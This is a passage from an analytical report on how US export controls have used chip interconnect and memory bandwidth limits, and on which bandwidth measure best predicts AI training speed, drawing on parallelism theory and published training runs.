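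Officials told reporters that the density test would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*. It does, but both chips would be covered without it. The A800 has the same score as the A100, 4,992, so the 4,800 threshold covered it once low bandwidth no longer exempted a chip. The density test makes a difference mainly for chips that score below that threshold.

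BIS had to accept a broader rule in return. Nvidia disclosed on 24 October 2023 that the restrictions covered its L40S as well as the A100, A800, H100 and H800, and that they took effect immediately instead of in mid-November (Fortune, 2023). The L40S has no NVLink, so it would have been far below 600 GB/s two-way, and it is a poor choice for a large training run. CSET also found that the 2023 test covered high-performing gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, beyond those needed to train the most advanced models. To soften the effect, BIS applied lighter rules to chips that their makers hadn't designed or marketed for data centres. According to CSET, a high-bandwidth connection socket is one sign that a chip is meant for data centres, so interconnect remained relevant as evidence of a chip's purpose.

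This episode is weaker evidence against bandwidth caps than it may seem. The 2022 limit was generous, since an A800 kept two thirds of the A100's NVLink bandwidth. The rule also exempted any chip that stayed below either the bandwidth threshold or the performance threshold. A much lower bandwidth limit, or one that applied regardless of a chip's performance score, would have made the workaround less attractive to Nvidia. The episode does show that a company can quickly cut a chip's bandwidth without changing anything else about it.

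After BIS removed the bandwidth limit, Nvidia kept the H100's full NVLink bandwidth in its next chip for China, the H20, and instead cut arithmetic performance to about 15% of the H100's. The H20 scored about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, just below the lower tier's thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

| Chip | Total processing performance | NVLink, two-way | NVLink-to-compute ratio at 16 bits, one-way |
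|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 962 bytes per million operations |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 641 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 455 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 202 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 GB/s | about 3,040 |

The ratio rose about fifteenfold from the H800 to the H20. Each rule limited a different quantity, and each time Nvidia reduced that quantity and kept the others as high as it could.

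### Later rules turned to memory bandwidth

When US chip controls began using bandwidth again, they mostly used the bandwidth between a chip and its own memory, which does not count as interconnect bandwidth. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for serving a model because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters as it produces text.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside an AI processor. The controls cover stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. This is a rare legal limit on a ratio that includes bandwidth, but it divides bandwidth by area rather than by arithmetic speed.

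In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain a licence before selling China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. The Financial Times then reported the numbers that Intel had given its Chinese customers. A chip would need a licence if it reached any of these limits:

- 1,400 GB/s of total memory bandwidth
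- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The combined limit stops a designer from keeping memory bandwidth and input/output bandwidth each just under its own limit. A chip with 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth and 800 GB/s of input/output bandwidth would pass each separate test but fail the combined one, with a total of 1,800 GB/s.

The reported figures don't specify whether input and output bandwidth was counted in one direction or both. If BIS counted both, as in 2022, the H20's NVLink and host connection together come to about 1,028 GB/s, slightly under the limit. Its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s was almost three times the memory limit, so the memory limit covered the H20, but the interconnect limit alone probably wouldn't have. BIS also set these requirements in letters to individual companies instead of a published regulation, so they are a poor source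 of wording for anyone drafting a cap.

BIS again left interconnect bandwidth out of its criteria in January 2026, when it opened a route for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It would review licence applications case by case, subject to other conditions, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, with a processing performance of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Its two-way NVLink bandwidth of 900 GB/s is one and a half times the 2022 limit.

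### Deciding which machines count as one cluster

Thirteen days after BIS dropped interconnect from its chip rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold for computing clusters based on both arithmetic speed and network speed. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the threshold covered machines in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and "data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" (12.5 GB/s one-way).

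At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s. The machines also had to be "transitively connected", which means that if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, all three belong to the same cluster.

The wording did not make clear whether the limit of 100 gigabits per second applied to a cable, a machine or some larger total. If a server has eight network ports of 100 gigabits per second each (12.5 GB/s one-way), no single port is over the limit, but the server's total is eight times the limit. A company could have argued for either reading.

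In September 2024 BIS proposed to raise the figure to 300 gigabits per second, or 37.5 GB/s one-way. Network ports commonly run at 100, 200 or 400 gigabits per second. If the figure applies to a single port, the original definition would include networks with 200-gigabit ports, while the proposed one would include only those with ports of 400 gigabits or more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalised the proposal.

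The order provides almost no evidence of how companies respond to a network threshold. It only required them to file a report, so they had little reason to slow down an expensive network to avoid reporting.

The rule that BIS adopted in November 2026 sets its threshold without a bandwidth figure. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across chips. That is roughly 760 H100s, or about 86 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which score about 140,000 each at their training peaks. One 72-chip Rubin rack would stay under the threshold at about 10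 million, and two would exceed it.

Sites count together if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole over a network. The definition depends on what the sites do together and sets no minimum connection speed, so an operator can't avoid it by staying just below one. But it also seems to cover sites that share other work over connections far too slow for joint training. The firm expects industry to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

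### Which units have a legal precedent

| Unit | Where regulators used it | Limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per link, one-way | Wassenaar and US entry 4A003.g | More than 2.0 GB/s | Still on the list |
| Per-chip bandwidth, two-way | US entry 3A090, October 2022 | 600 GB/s | BIS removed it in 2023 |
| Per-chip bandwidth, two-way | US entry 3A991.p, October 2022 | 150 GB/s | Still on the list, with light controls |
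| Input and output bandwidth, direction not reported | US licence letters, April 2025 | 1,100 GB/s | BIS left it out of the January 2026 test |
| Data-centre network speed | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | More than 12.5 GB/s one-way | President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Memory bandwidth | US licensing policy, January 2026 | Below 6,500 GB/s for case-by-case review | Replaced interconnect as the bandwidth test |

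Of the main candidates for a cap, only per-chip bandwidth has a clear precedent as a legal limit. None of these laws uses aggregate domain bandwidth, bisection bandwidth or the ratio of interconnect bandwidth to arithmetic. Boundary bandwidth appears in proposals for pods but not in these laws. The closest they come to it is the definition of linked data centres, which doesn't set a speed.

Even the surviving per-chip bandwidth limit has almost no practical effect on AI chips. Entry 3A991.p covers chips with at least 150 GB/s of two-way bandwidth or at least 8 trillion operations per second. The A100 performs 39 times that many operations at 16 bits, so an exporter can classify it without adding up the bandwidth of its links.

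## Which quantity should training speed depend on, in theory?

Per-chip bandwidth is the only candidate with a clear legal precedent, and it also sets the speed of the most common data exchange in training. The speed of other exchanges depends more on the wiring between chips, or on how many chips share the fastest links. Most of the calculations need only a chip's peak arithmetic rate *C* in operations per second, its one-way bandwidth *W* to other AI chips in bytes per second, and the number of chips *N*.

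### Adding up gradients

In data parallelism, each chip ends a step with its own gradients, and an all-reduce gives every chip their sum. One common method arranges the chips in a ring. Each chip divides its gradients, *V* bytes in all, into *N* equal blocks.

1. Every chip sends one block to the next chip, which adds its own version of that block and passes the result on. After *N* − 1 rounds, each chip holds the finished total for one block.
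2. The chips pass the finished blocks around the ring. After another *N* − 1 rounds, every chip has all of them.

Each chip sends *V*/*N* bytes in each of 2(*N* − 1) rounds, for a total of 1.75*V* with 8 chips, 1.97*V* with 72 and almost 2*V* with 4,096. The time therefore levels off near 2*V*/*W* as chips are added. How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them* derives the same formula for TPUs. The bandwidth it calls "bidirectional" is the total that one chip sends over its two ring links, so it is a one-way figure.

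No method can avoid this traffic if the participants do all the adding. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any such all-reduce, at least one participant must send 2*V*(*N* − 1)/*N* bytes. If switches add gradients in transit, as some of Nvidia's can, each chip sends its gradients once and receives the total once, which nearly halves the time.

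The way chips are wired together has little effect on how long a large all-reduce takes. An all-reduce has two halves, which match the two stages above, and *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) shows that a simple ring completes each half in the shortest possible time if all of a chip's links go to its ring neighbours. In the earlier example of 4,096 chips with six links each, a ring, a torus and a non-blocking switch fabric would all finish a large all-reduce in about the same time, although the fabric has 2,048 times the ring's bisection bandwidth.

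Bisection bandwidth sets only a very low minimum on the time needed to sum the gradients. Every total combines gradients from both halves of the machine, so *V* bytes have to cross the cut in each direction. This takes at least *V* divided by the one-way bisection bandwidth, which is longer than 2*V*/*W* only if the whole cut carries less than half of what a single chip can send.

Very long rings do have a problem with delay. *Sharded Matrices* estimates that each hop between TPUs takes about a microsecond, however little data it carries. Data may have to travel 2,048 hops around the ring but only 24 through the torus. At 300 GB/s one-way per chip, delay would limit speed more than bandwidth for arrays smaller than about 0.6 GB in the ring and 7 MB in the torus. The full gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters are much larger, at 140 GB with two bytes per parameter.

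### How many tokens each chip needs

Whether 2*V*/*W* is a long time depends on how much arithmetic the chips can do meanwhile. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about four operations per parameter for each token. If a model has *P* parameters and each chip handles *b* tokens per step, the arithmetic takes 4*Pb*/*C* seconds. At two bytes per gradient, *V* is 2*P*, so the all-reduce takes 4*P*/*W* seconds. How To Scale Your Model compares the two times, and almost everything cancels. The links keep up as long as

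*b* > *C*/*W*

The number of tokens per chip must exceed the chip's arithmetic rate divided by its one-way bandwidth, which is the inverse of the bandwidth-to-compute ratio. Model size doesn't matter, because a larger model increases arithmetic and communication in the same proportion. Using four-byte gradients instead of two-byte ones would double the required number of tokens per chip.

A TPU v5p does 459 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has about 540 GB/s of one-way bandwidth, so each chip needs about 850 tokens per step, and a full pod of 8,960 chips needs a batch of 7.6 million tokens.

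Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's Ascend 950DT are much further apart. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* product page gives totals for a cabinet of 64 chips, which work out to 0.92 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second and 1.68 TB/s of two-way bandwidth per chip. For Rubin, the calculation uses 3 TB/s of two-way bandwidth, from Nvidia's specification table.

| Chip | Number format | Peak operations per second | Bandwidth, one-way | Tokens needed per chip |
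|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4.0 × 10^15 | 1.5 TB/s | 2,670 |
| Ascend 950DT | 16-bit | 0.49 × 10^15 | 0.84 TB/s | 580 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 1.5 TB/s | 11,700 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8-bit | 0.92 × 10^15 | 0.84 TB/s | 1,090 |

The 8-bit rows assume that chips calculate with 8-bit numbers but still exchange 16-bit gradients. If the gradients are also 8-bit, both thresholds halve. Huawei's earlier figures lead to a similar result. In the Huawei keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) announced 10^15 8-bit operations per second and 2 TB/s of bandwidth, without saying whether the bandwidth was one-way or two-way. If it was two-way, as the product page suggests, the chip would need 1,000 tokens.

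The Ascend tolerates small batches because its arithmetic is slow, not because its links are unusually fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts the Ascend's 8-bit performance at roughly half that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

The ratio leaves out the total arithmetic rate that a developer can sustain, which matters for a cap. If a developer divides a batch of *B* tokens among as many chips as the links can support, the number of chips is *BW*/*C*. Multiplying this by *C* gives a total rate of *B* × *W*, which doesn't depend on the speed of each chip.

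For example, How To Scale Your Model considers a batch of 16 million tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B. At 8 bits, that batch would keep at most about 1,370 Rubins or 14,600 Ascends busy. The Rubins would do a total of 24 × 10^18 operations per second and the Ascends 13 × 10^18. One Rubin calculates 19 times as fast as one Ascend, but the largest useful group of Rubins is only 1.8 times as fast as the largest useful group of Ascends, because each Rubin has 1.8 times the bandwidth. So in pure data parallelism, the ratio of bandwidth to computing speed determines how many chips a developer can use efficiently, while per-chip bandwidth determines how fast the run can go.

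Enlarging the batch helps developers only up to a point. Beyond a certain size, the gradients contain almost no random noise, so additional tokens improve each step less, and training can become unstable. Meanwhile, according to slides on large-scale training by Narayanan, a computer scientist, models stayed about the same size while their training data grew, so developers added GPUs to finish sooner, which left each GPU with a smaller part of the batch.

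About 1,370 Rubins would fill 19 racks, so their gradients also have to cross the scale-out network, where each GPU has only 0.225 TB/s one-way. But the GPUs in a rack can first add up their gradients over NVLink, so that each holds the rack's total for 1/72 of the parameters. Each then exchanges only that slice with its counterparts in other racks. With the scale-out bandwidth, the threshold *C*/*W* is about 78,000 tokens per rack, or 1,080 per GPU, well below the 11,700 per GPU that NVLink requires. How To Scale Your Model gives a similar threshold of 71,000 tokens per group for TPU v5p, which is only 8 per chip in a full pod.

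With data parallelism between groups, training speed therefore depends on the total bandwidth leaving each group, or boundary bandwidth. Larger groups need less outside bandwidth per chip.

### Splitting one layer between chips

Tensor parallelism has a different limit, because its traffic grows with the batch. How To Scale Your Model uses a simplified layer that expands each token's list of *D* numbers to a longer list of *F* numbers and then shrinks it back to *D*. The forward pass takes 4*DF* operations per token, so if *Y* chips share the layer, each does 4*DF*/*Y*.

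Before the calculation, every chip has to gather the full list of *D* numbers. Afterwards the chips add up their partial results and divide the total among themselves. At two bytes per number, each exchange moves about 2*D* bytes per token through every chip, or 4*D* in all, however many chips there are. More chips mean less arithmetic for each but the same communication, and the links keep up only if

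*Y* < *F* × *W*/*C*

The number of tokens has disappeared, so a larger batch doesn't help. A wider model does, because it has a larger *F*.

Llama 3 70B has an *F* of about 30,000. At 16 bits, an H100's NVLink would support a group of 13 chips, but the standard server contains only eight. Extending the group over the scale-out network, at 50 GB/s one-way per GPU, would reduce the limit to 1.5 chips, so splitting a layer across servers isn't worthwhile. A larger scale-up domain would therefore let this server use larger groups, but faster NVLink would not. Rubin is limited by its links instead, which support a group of only 11 chips at 16 bits in a domain of 72. The Ascend's limit is about 52 chips, which nearly fills its 64-chip cabinet.

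Tensor parallelism also reduces the number of tokens each chip needs for data parallelism. When *Y* chips share one copy of the model, each has only 1/*Y* of the gradients to exchange, so it needs *C*/(*WY*) tokens instead of *C*/*W*. Since the largest workable *Y* is *FW*/*C*, the minimum falls to roughly (*C*/*W*)²/*F*. Because *C*/*W* is squared, halving the bandwidth quadruples the number of tokens each chip needs. For TPU v5p, How To Scale Your Model calculates that combining the two methods reduces the minimum from about 850 tokens per chip to about 100. A developer could then spread the same batch over eight times as many chips.

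Lockwood's *llm training* describes a typical combination for Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism across 16 servers, and data parallelism to reach a thousand.

### Sending tokens to experts

Mixture-of-experts models need an all-to-all exchange, and here the wiring finally matters. Suppose each chip has *S* bytes to send, in equal shares for every chip. Half of each chip's data is for chips in the other half of the machine. There are *N*/2 chips on each side, so *NS*/4 bytes have to cross the cut in each direction. The exchange therefore takes at least

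*NS* / (4 × one-way bisection bandwidth)

*Efficient All-to-All Collective Communication Schedules for Direct-Connect Topologies* (Basu, Pal and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit as a maximum rate for each pair of chips. A chip also needs at least *S*/*W* seconds to send its own data, and the longer of the two minimum times applies.

In a non-blocking fabric, each chip's own links limit the speed of the exchange. In a cubic torus with *k* chips along each side and links of *w* bytes per second one-way, the bisection is 2*k*²*w*, so the exchange takes at least *kS*/(8*w*) seconds, where *S* is the number of bytes each chip sends. Doubling *k* therefore doubles this minimum, even if *S* stays the same. For 4,096 chips with six links each, the result differs greatly from that for all-reduce.

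| Wiring of the 4,096 chips | Time for a large all-reduce | Time for an all-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blocking switch fabric | 1 | 1 |
| 16 × 16 × 16 torus | about 1 | 12 |
| Ring, three links to each neighbour | about 1 | 1,024 |

The reason is that data for a distant chip takes up capacity on every link along the way. A block travels an average of 12 hops in this torus and 1,024 in the ring, the same numbers as in the table. *Sharded Matrices* uses this reasoning to derive a formula that matches the bisection limit exactly. Google engineers noted in slides for the 2020 Hot Chips conference that bisection can limit all-to-all traffic on a torus.

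Better wiring can reduce the number of hops without adding links. Basu and colleagues prove that when each of *N* chips has a fixed number of direct links and sends a fixed amount of data to every other chip, the total time grows at least in proportion to *N* log *N*. For 4,096 chips with six links each, their bound implies an average of at least 4.5 hops, compared with 12 for the torus. They also simulate generalised Kautz graphs, a family of networks that comes close to the bound. With four links per chip, these were about 2.4 times as fast as a two-dimensional torus at large sizes.

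Aggregate bandwidth determines the speed of an all-to-all exchange only when the fabric is non-blocking and the total amount of data is fixed. The time taken is then the total data divided by the one-way aggregate bandwidth, but a limit on bisection bandwidth would have the same effect in this case.

Developers can also keep the exchange inside a smaller group of GPUs. *Breaking through network wall*, a 2026 presentation at the Hot Interconnects conference, compares two ways of running a model with 2,304 experts on 2,304 GPUs. The first puts one expert on each GPU, so the all-to-all spans the whole machine. The second puts 36 experts on each GPU and confines the exchange to groups of 64. This shortens the paths but uses more of each GPU's memory for experts. It also means that the exchange depends on the bisection bandwidth of each group rather than that of the whole machine.

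In *expert parallelism*, Lockwood calculates the traffic for a DeepSeek model with 58 mixture-of-experts layers. Without restrictions on which experts a token can use, each GPU would have 54 GB of all-to-all traffic in the forward pass and another 54 GB in the backward pass. Sending 54 GB at 50 GB/s one-way takes 1.1 seconds. DeepSeek reduced the traffic on the slower network by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers, or 32 GPUs.

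The bandwidth-to-compute ratio matters here too. An expert that expands each token to *E* numbers does about 4*DE* operations on it, while sending the token to the expert and back moves 4*D* bytes. Even in a non-blocking fabric, the links therefore keep up only if *E* exceeds *C*/*W*. A larger batch doesn't help, because it increases arithmetic and traffic in the same proportion. So a bandwidth cap slows models with many small experts the most. On a torus, the required expert width rises with the number of hops.

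### Passing work down a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism needs far less bandwidth, because a chip does several layers of arithmetic before it sends anything. Suppose each stage holds ten layers with an *F* of 30,000. In the forward pass, each stage does 40*DF* operations per token and then sends on *D* numbers, or 2*D* bytes. The link keeps up with the arithmetic if *W* is greater than *C*/600,000. For Rubin at 8 bits, that is 29 GB/s one-way, about 2% of its NVLink bandwidth. The Ascend needs about 1.5 GB/s one-way.

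Dividing the work into stages leaves chips idle some of the time, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first batch reaches it and the first stage has to wait for results to come back. Developers shorten the wait by dividing the batch into "microbatches" that follow one another through the stages. In a basic schedule with *p* stages and *m* microbatches, chips are idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time, which is 88% for eight stages with one microbatch and 18% with 32. More elaborate schedules reduce this further. DeepSeek, for instance, split the backward pass into two parts and used one of them to fill idle time.

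Like tensor parallelism, pipelining reduces the gradients that each chip exchanges. With eight stages, each chip holds an eighth of the model, and the batch of 16 million tokens could in principle keep about 11,000 Rubins busy instead of 1,370. In general, the arithmetic rate that a developer can sustain is the batch size multiplied by the per-chip bandwidth and the number of chips that share one copy of the model. A developer under a bandwidth cap could recover some of the lost speed by using more stages, until there were no more layers to divide or the idle time became too long.

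### Why more bandwidth eventually stops helping

Chips can calculate and communicate at the same time, so a step takes about as long as the slower of the two. Once communication is faster than calculation, adding bandwidth barely shortens the step. For data parallelism, the two take equal time when *W* equals *C*/*b*. Below that point, halving the bandwidth doubles the length of the step.

The table applies this rule to Rubin at 8 bits, assuming fully sharded data parallelism. With this method, chips also fetch parameters during the forward pass, so the same threshold applies to the whole step. Speeds are percentages of the chip's speed with unlimited bandwidth.

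| Per-chip bandwidth, one-way | 5,000 tokens per chip | 20,000 tokens per chip | 80,000 tokens per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 TB/s (no cap) | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 TB/s | 21% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.2 TB/s | 6% | 23% | 91% |
| 0.05 TB/s | 1% | 6% | 23% |

On identical hardware, a cap of 0.75 TB/s one-way would thus halve the speed of one run, slow another by 14% and leave a third unaffected. Regulators can't match a bandwidth figure to a fixed loss of training speed without also assuming a batch size and a number of chips. When chips exchange data for tensor or expert parallelism, regulators have to assume the width of the model or its experts instead.

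An operator whose chips are waiting for data can also use fewer of them. Each remaining chip then gets more tokens, and in this simple model, removing chips doesn't slow the run until the links can keep up with the chips that remain. The operator can use the spare chips for a different run. A bandwidth cap therefore limits the speed of a single training run much more than the total amount of training an operator can do.

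On real chips, the threshold is lower and less sharp. How To Scale Your Model assumes in its examples that chips reach 40% to 50% of their peak arithmetic rate. At 40%, calculations take two and a half times as long as at the peak rate, so a cap would have to be two and a half times lower to have any effect. Communication is also harder to overlap with arithmetic in tensor parallelism than in data parallelism. With no overlap, the two times add, so halving the bandwidth would lengthen a step by 9% even if communication had taken only a tenth as long as arithmetic.

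Network latency is another reason more bandwidth stops helping at very large scale. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* argues that latency eventually limits how far developers can expand a cluster, even if they accept poor efficiency.

| Exchange | Used for | Quantity that sets the speed | Does a larger batch relieve the links? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce within a domain | Data parallelism | Per-chip bandwidth; the bandwidth-to-compute ratio determines how many tokens each chip needs | Yes |
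| All-reduce between groups | Data parallelism across racks or pods | Boundary bandwidth of each group | Yes |
| Gathering and adding activations | Tensor parallelism | Bandwidth-to-compute ratio and the number of chips in the scale-up domain | No |
| All-to-all on a torus or other restricted network | Expert parallelism | Bisection bandwidth of the group that shares the experts | No |
| All-to-all on a non-blocking fabric | Expert parallelism | Per-chip bandwidth, relative to compute | No |
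| Passing activations to the next stage | Pipeline parallelism | Per-chip bandwidth, but a small amount is enough | No, but it reduces idle time |

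## What do real training systems show?

The ideal experiment would train one model on identical chips and change one property of the network at a time. Nobody appears to have published such a test for all four quantities, or a statistical study that regresses training speed on several measures of bandwidth. MLPerf, the best-known set of industry speed tests, doesn't provide this evidence either. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such benchmarks for publishing a few overall results without the records needed to explain them. The available evidence therefore comes from individual training runs, rewired clusters and simulations, and most of the comparisons change more than one thing.

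### How DeepSeek coped with slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's export version of the H100. Each H800 has 200 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s for the H100. Only about 160 GB/s of that was achievable in practice, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Each GPU also had a network card with 50 GB/s in each direction, about the same as in an ordinary H100 cluster.

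The engineers changed the model as well as the software:

- They gave up tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient over the slower links. The earlier formula predicts this. For layers as wide as those of Llama 3 70B, it allows groups of 13 H100s but only 6 H800s, which is fewer than the eight in a server.
- They relied on pipeline parallelism, with a schedule that sends tokens to experts while the chips do other calculations.
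- As noted earlier, they limited each token to experts on four servers. A token crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes copies to the other GPUs there. A token whose eight experts sat on eight servers would have crossed eight times, so the limit halves the worst case.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic. They also tried a more compact format for the return trip, but dropped it because packing and unpacking the data could add an overhead of 50% to 100%.

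These workarounds had drawbacks. Up to 20 of the 132 processor cores on each chip moved data instead of training the model. If all 20 had been free, the chip would have had 18% more cores for arithmetic, although an H100 would have needed some of them for communication too. The pipeline also left chips idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second step. The limit on experts restricted the model itself, and a developer with faster links could have avoided it.

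Even so, the run was efficient. Zhao and colleagues report 432 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 44% of the chip's 16-bit peak. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,000 H100s with full-speed NVLink. The comparison favors DeepSeek because it did much of its arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high, and used an eighth as many GPUs. DeepSeek didn't also train V3 on H100s, so exactly how much the slower links slowed training is unknown. But cutting NVLink bandwidth by more than half clearly did not stop a capable team from training a large model efficiently.

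The H800 can't show whether per-chip bandwidth or the bandwidth-to-compute ratio is the better measure. Nvidia reduced the chip's bandwidth and left its compute unchanged, so both measures fell by 56%.

### What happens when the network card slows down

*TRANSIT* (2026) provides a more direct measurement. It describes software that keeps some of a model's data in ordinary server memory so that fewer GPUs can train the model. The paper compares the same jobs run with network cards at 50 GB/s and 12.5 GB/s, both one-way.

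| Training method | GPUs | Speed that remained after the fourfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded data parallelism | 24 | 67% |
| The same, with TRANSIT | 8 | 77% |
| Sharded data and tensor parallelism | 16 | 42% |
| The same, with TRANSIT | 8 | 67% |

Speed fell in every case, but by much less than bandwidth did. The operator could recover some efficiency by using fewer chips, as theory suggests. With the slow cards, each of 8 GPUs running TRANSIT did 161 trillion operations per second, compared with 112 trillion for each of 16 GPUs without it. The smaller group was 44% more efficient per chip, but its total speed was 28% lower. These jobs were small, and a run on thousands of GPUs might respond differently.

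Cutting NVLink bandwidth had very different effects from cutting network card bandwidth. DeepSeek had 250 GB/s less one-way NVLink bandwidth per chip and worked around most of the effects. The jobs in *TRANSIT* had only 37.5 GB/s less one-way network card bandwidth per chip, and one of them lost more than half its speed. These cases involved different models and software, but a simulation in *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) gave a similar result for a trillion-parameter model.

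| Change in bandwidth, one-way | Faster steps with 8 GPUs per domain | Faster steps with 256 GPUs per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Network card, from 12.5 to 50 GB/s | 35.9% | 8.0% |
| Links inside the domain, from 300 to 1,200 GB/s | 8.0% | 13.3% |

The network card matters more than the fast links in small domains, but less in large ones. This is awkward for a per-chip cap on the total bandwidth of all links. NVLink makes up about 90% of an H100's combined NVLink and network bandwidth, so installing a slower network card would barely change the total, even though it might slow training a great deal.

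### Removing the top of the network

Large clusters of eight-GPU servers usually connect the first GPU in every server to one set of switches, the second GPU to another set, and so on. Engineers call each set a rail. Spine switches join the rails, so any GPU can reach any other at full speed.

Wang and colleagues argue that the spine is mostly unnecessary for training. They calculated the traffic for dense GPT-style models (those without experts) with up to a trillion parameters, spread over as many as 3,072 GPUs. More than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data, and tensor parallelism inside servers accounted for over 75% of the traffic. They predict that a cluster without a spine would train dense models just as fast, with a network that costs 38% to 77% less.

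Mixture-of-experts models do send data between rails. Without a spine, that data first has to cross NVLink to a GPU on the right rail. Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes an all-to-all exchange 8.2% slower on A100 servers and 11.2% slower on H100 servers. In their example, such exchanges make up 27% of the traffic, so a whole run would slow down by less.

The penalty is roughly the network card's speed divided by NVLink's speed. For an H100, it is 11% (50 GB/s divided by 450 GB/s, both one-way). For an H800, it would be 25%. A cap on NVLink would therefore make the spine more valuable, so a rule can't treat NVLink and network bandwidth as independent.

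These predictions date from 2023 and come from a model whose estimates of chip utilisation were off by 1.8% for a trillion-parameter GPT and 10.8% for one with 22 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek have since tested a very similar design on real hardware. They gave each of the eight GPUs in a server its own separate network, and compared this with a conventional network that joined the rails. When they trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, they processed 272.80 billion tokens a day with the separate networks and 272.52 billion with the joined network, a difference of 0.1%, which is within measurement error. One reason the results are so close is that the communication software passes data between rails over NVLink in both designs.

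Neither design reduces the bisection bandwidth of the whole machine, so these designs don't show that bisection bandwidth is unimportant for training. If the cut runs between servers, with half on each side, every GPU can still send data across at the full speed of its network card. If the cut runs between rails, no network cables cross it, but the NVLink connections in every server do, and those are faster. The narrowest cut therefore has the same capacity with or without a spine.

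An inspector who looked only at the scale-out network would measure a bisection bandwidth of zero, because no cables connect four of the rails to the other four. The same machine can score the maximum if NVLink counts as part of the network, although it trains at the same speed whichever definition is used.

### Clusters that really do have less bisection

Meta's Llama 3 cluster is a better test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes eight blocks of 3,072 GPUs, with full bisection bandwidth inside each block. The switches between blocks are "oversubscribed" seven to one, meaning they can carry only a seventh of the traffic the GPUs could send. This reduces the whole cluster's bisection bandwidth to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be.

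Meta used up to about 16,000 of these GPUs for Llama 3's main training run, too many to fit in five blocks, and still reached the 38% to 43% utilisation mentioned above. Meta had designed its software to keep traffic between blocks low, and Llama 3 is a dense model, so training it didn't involve sending tokens between experts. The result fits the earlier calculation for gradients summed in stages. Meta did not publish a matching run on a full-bisection network, so these figures can't rule out a small slowdown from oversubscription.

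Bisection bandwidth does matter in Google's TPU v4. Operators can "twist" its torus by changing where some of the wrap-around links lead, which raises the bisection bandwidth without adding links. Jouppi and colleagues found that in all-to-all exchanges, the twisted torus moved data 1.63 times as fast as the untwisted one on a block of 4 × 4 × 8 chips and 1.31 times as fast on a block of 4 × 8 × 8. Both versions had the same per-chip bandwidth, aggregate bandwidth and ratio to compute, so no one could have predicted the gain from those measures.

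However, the exchange is only one part of a training step. Jouppi and colleagues also report that whole jobs ran 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast after changes to the wiring, but they changed other training settings at the same time, so the contribution of bisection alone is unclear. In a one-day sample from November 2022, users chose the twisted version for 86% of the jobs whose shape allowed it, which suggests that they valued bisection.

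At the time, all-to-all traffic on TPUs came mainly from recommendation systems, which made up about a quarter of Google's machine-learning work. Mixture-of-experts language models now need the same kind of exchange. *Rail-only* and Llama 3 predate this shift, so they probably understate how much today's training runs depend on the wiring between chips.

### How well bisection predicts network speed in general

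Two older network engineering studies examined how well bisection bandwidth predicts how much data a network can carry. Both tested general data-centre traffic rather than model training.

*Measuring and Understanding Throughput of Network Topologies* (Abdu Jyothi, Singla and colleagues, 2014) compared the exact bisection of 115 networks of up to 20 switches with their throughput under a near-worst-case traffic pattern. Bisection accurately predicted throughput for five of the eight families of topology tested. Where the two differed, the average error was 7.6% and the largest was 56.3%. For larger networks, the paper used estimates of a related measure that allows the network to be divided into parts of unequal size, and these differed from throughput by up to a factor of three.

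The errors arise because a cut measures capacity at only one place. If data takes long routes, a network can run out of total capacity before its narrowest point is full.

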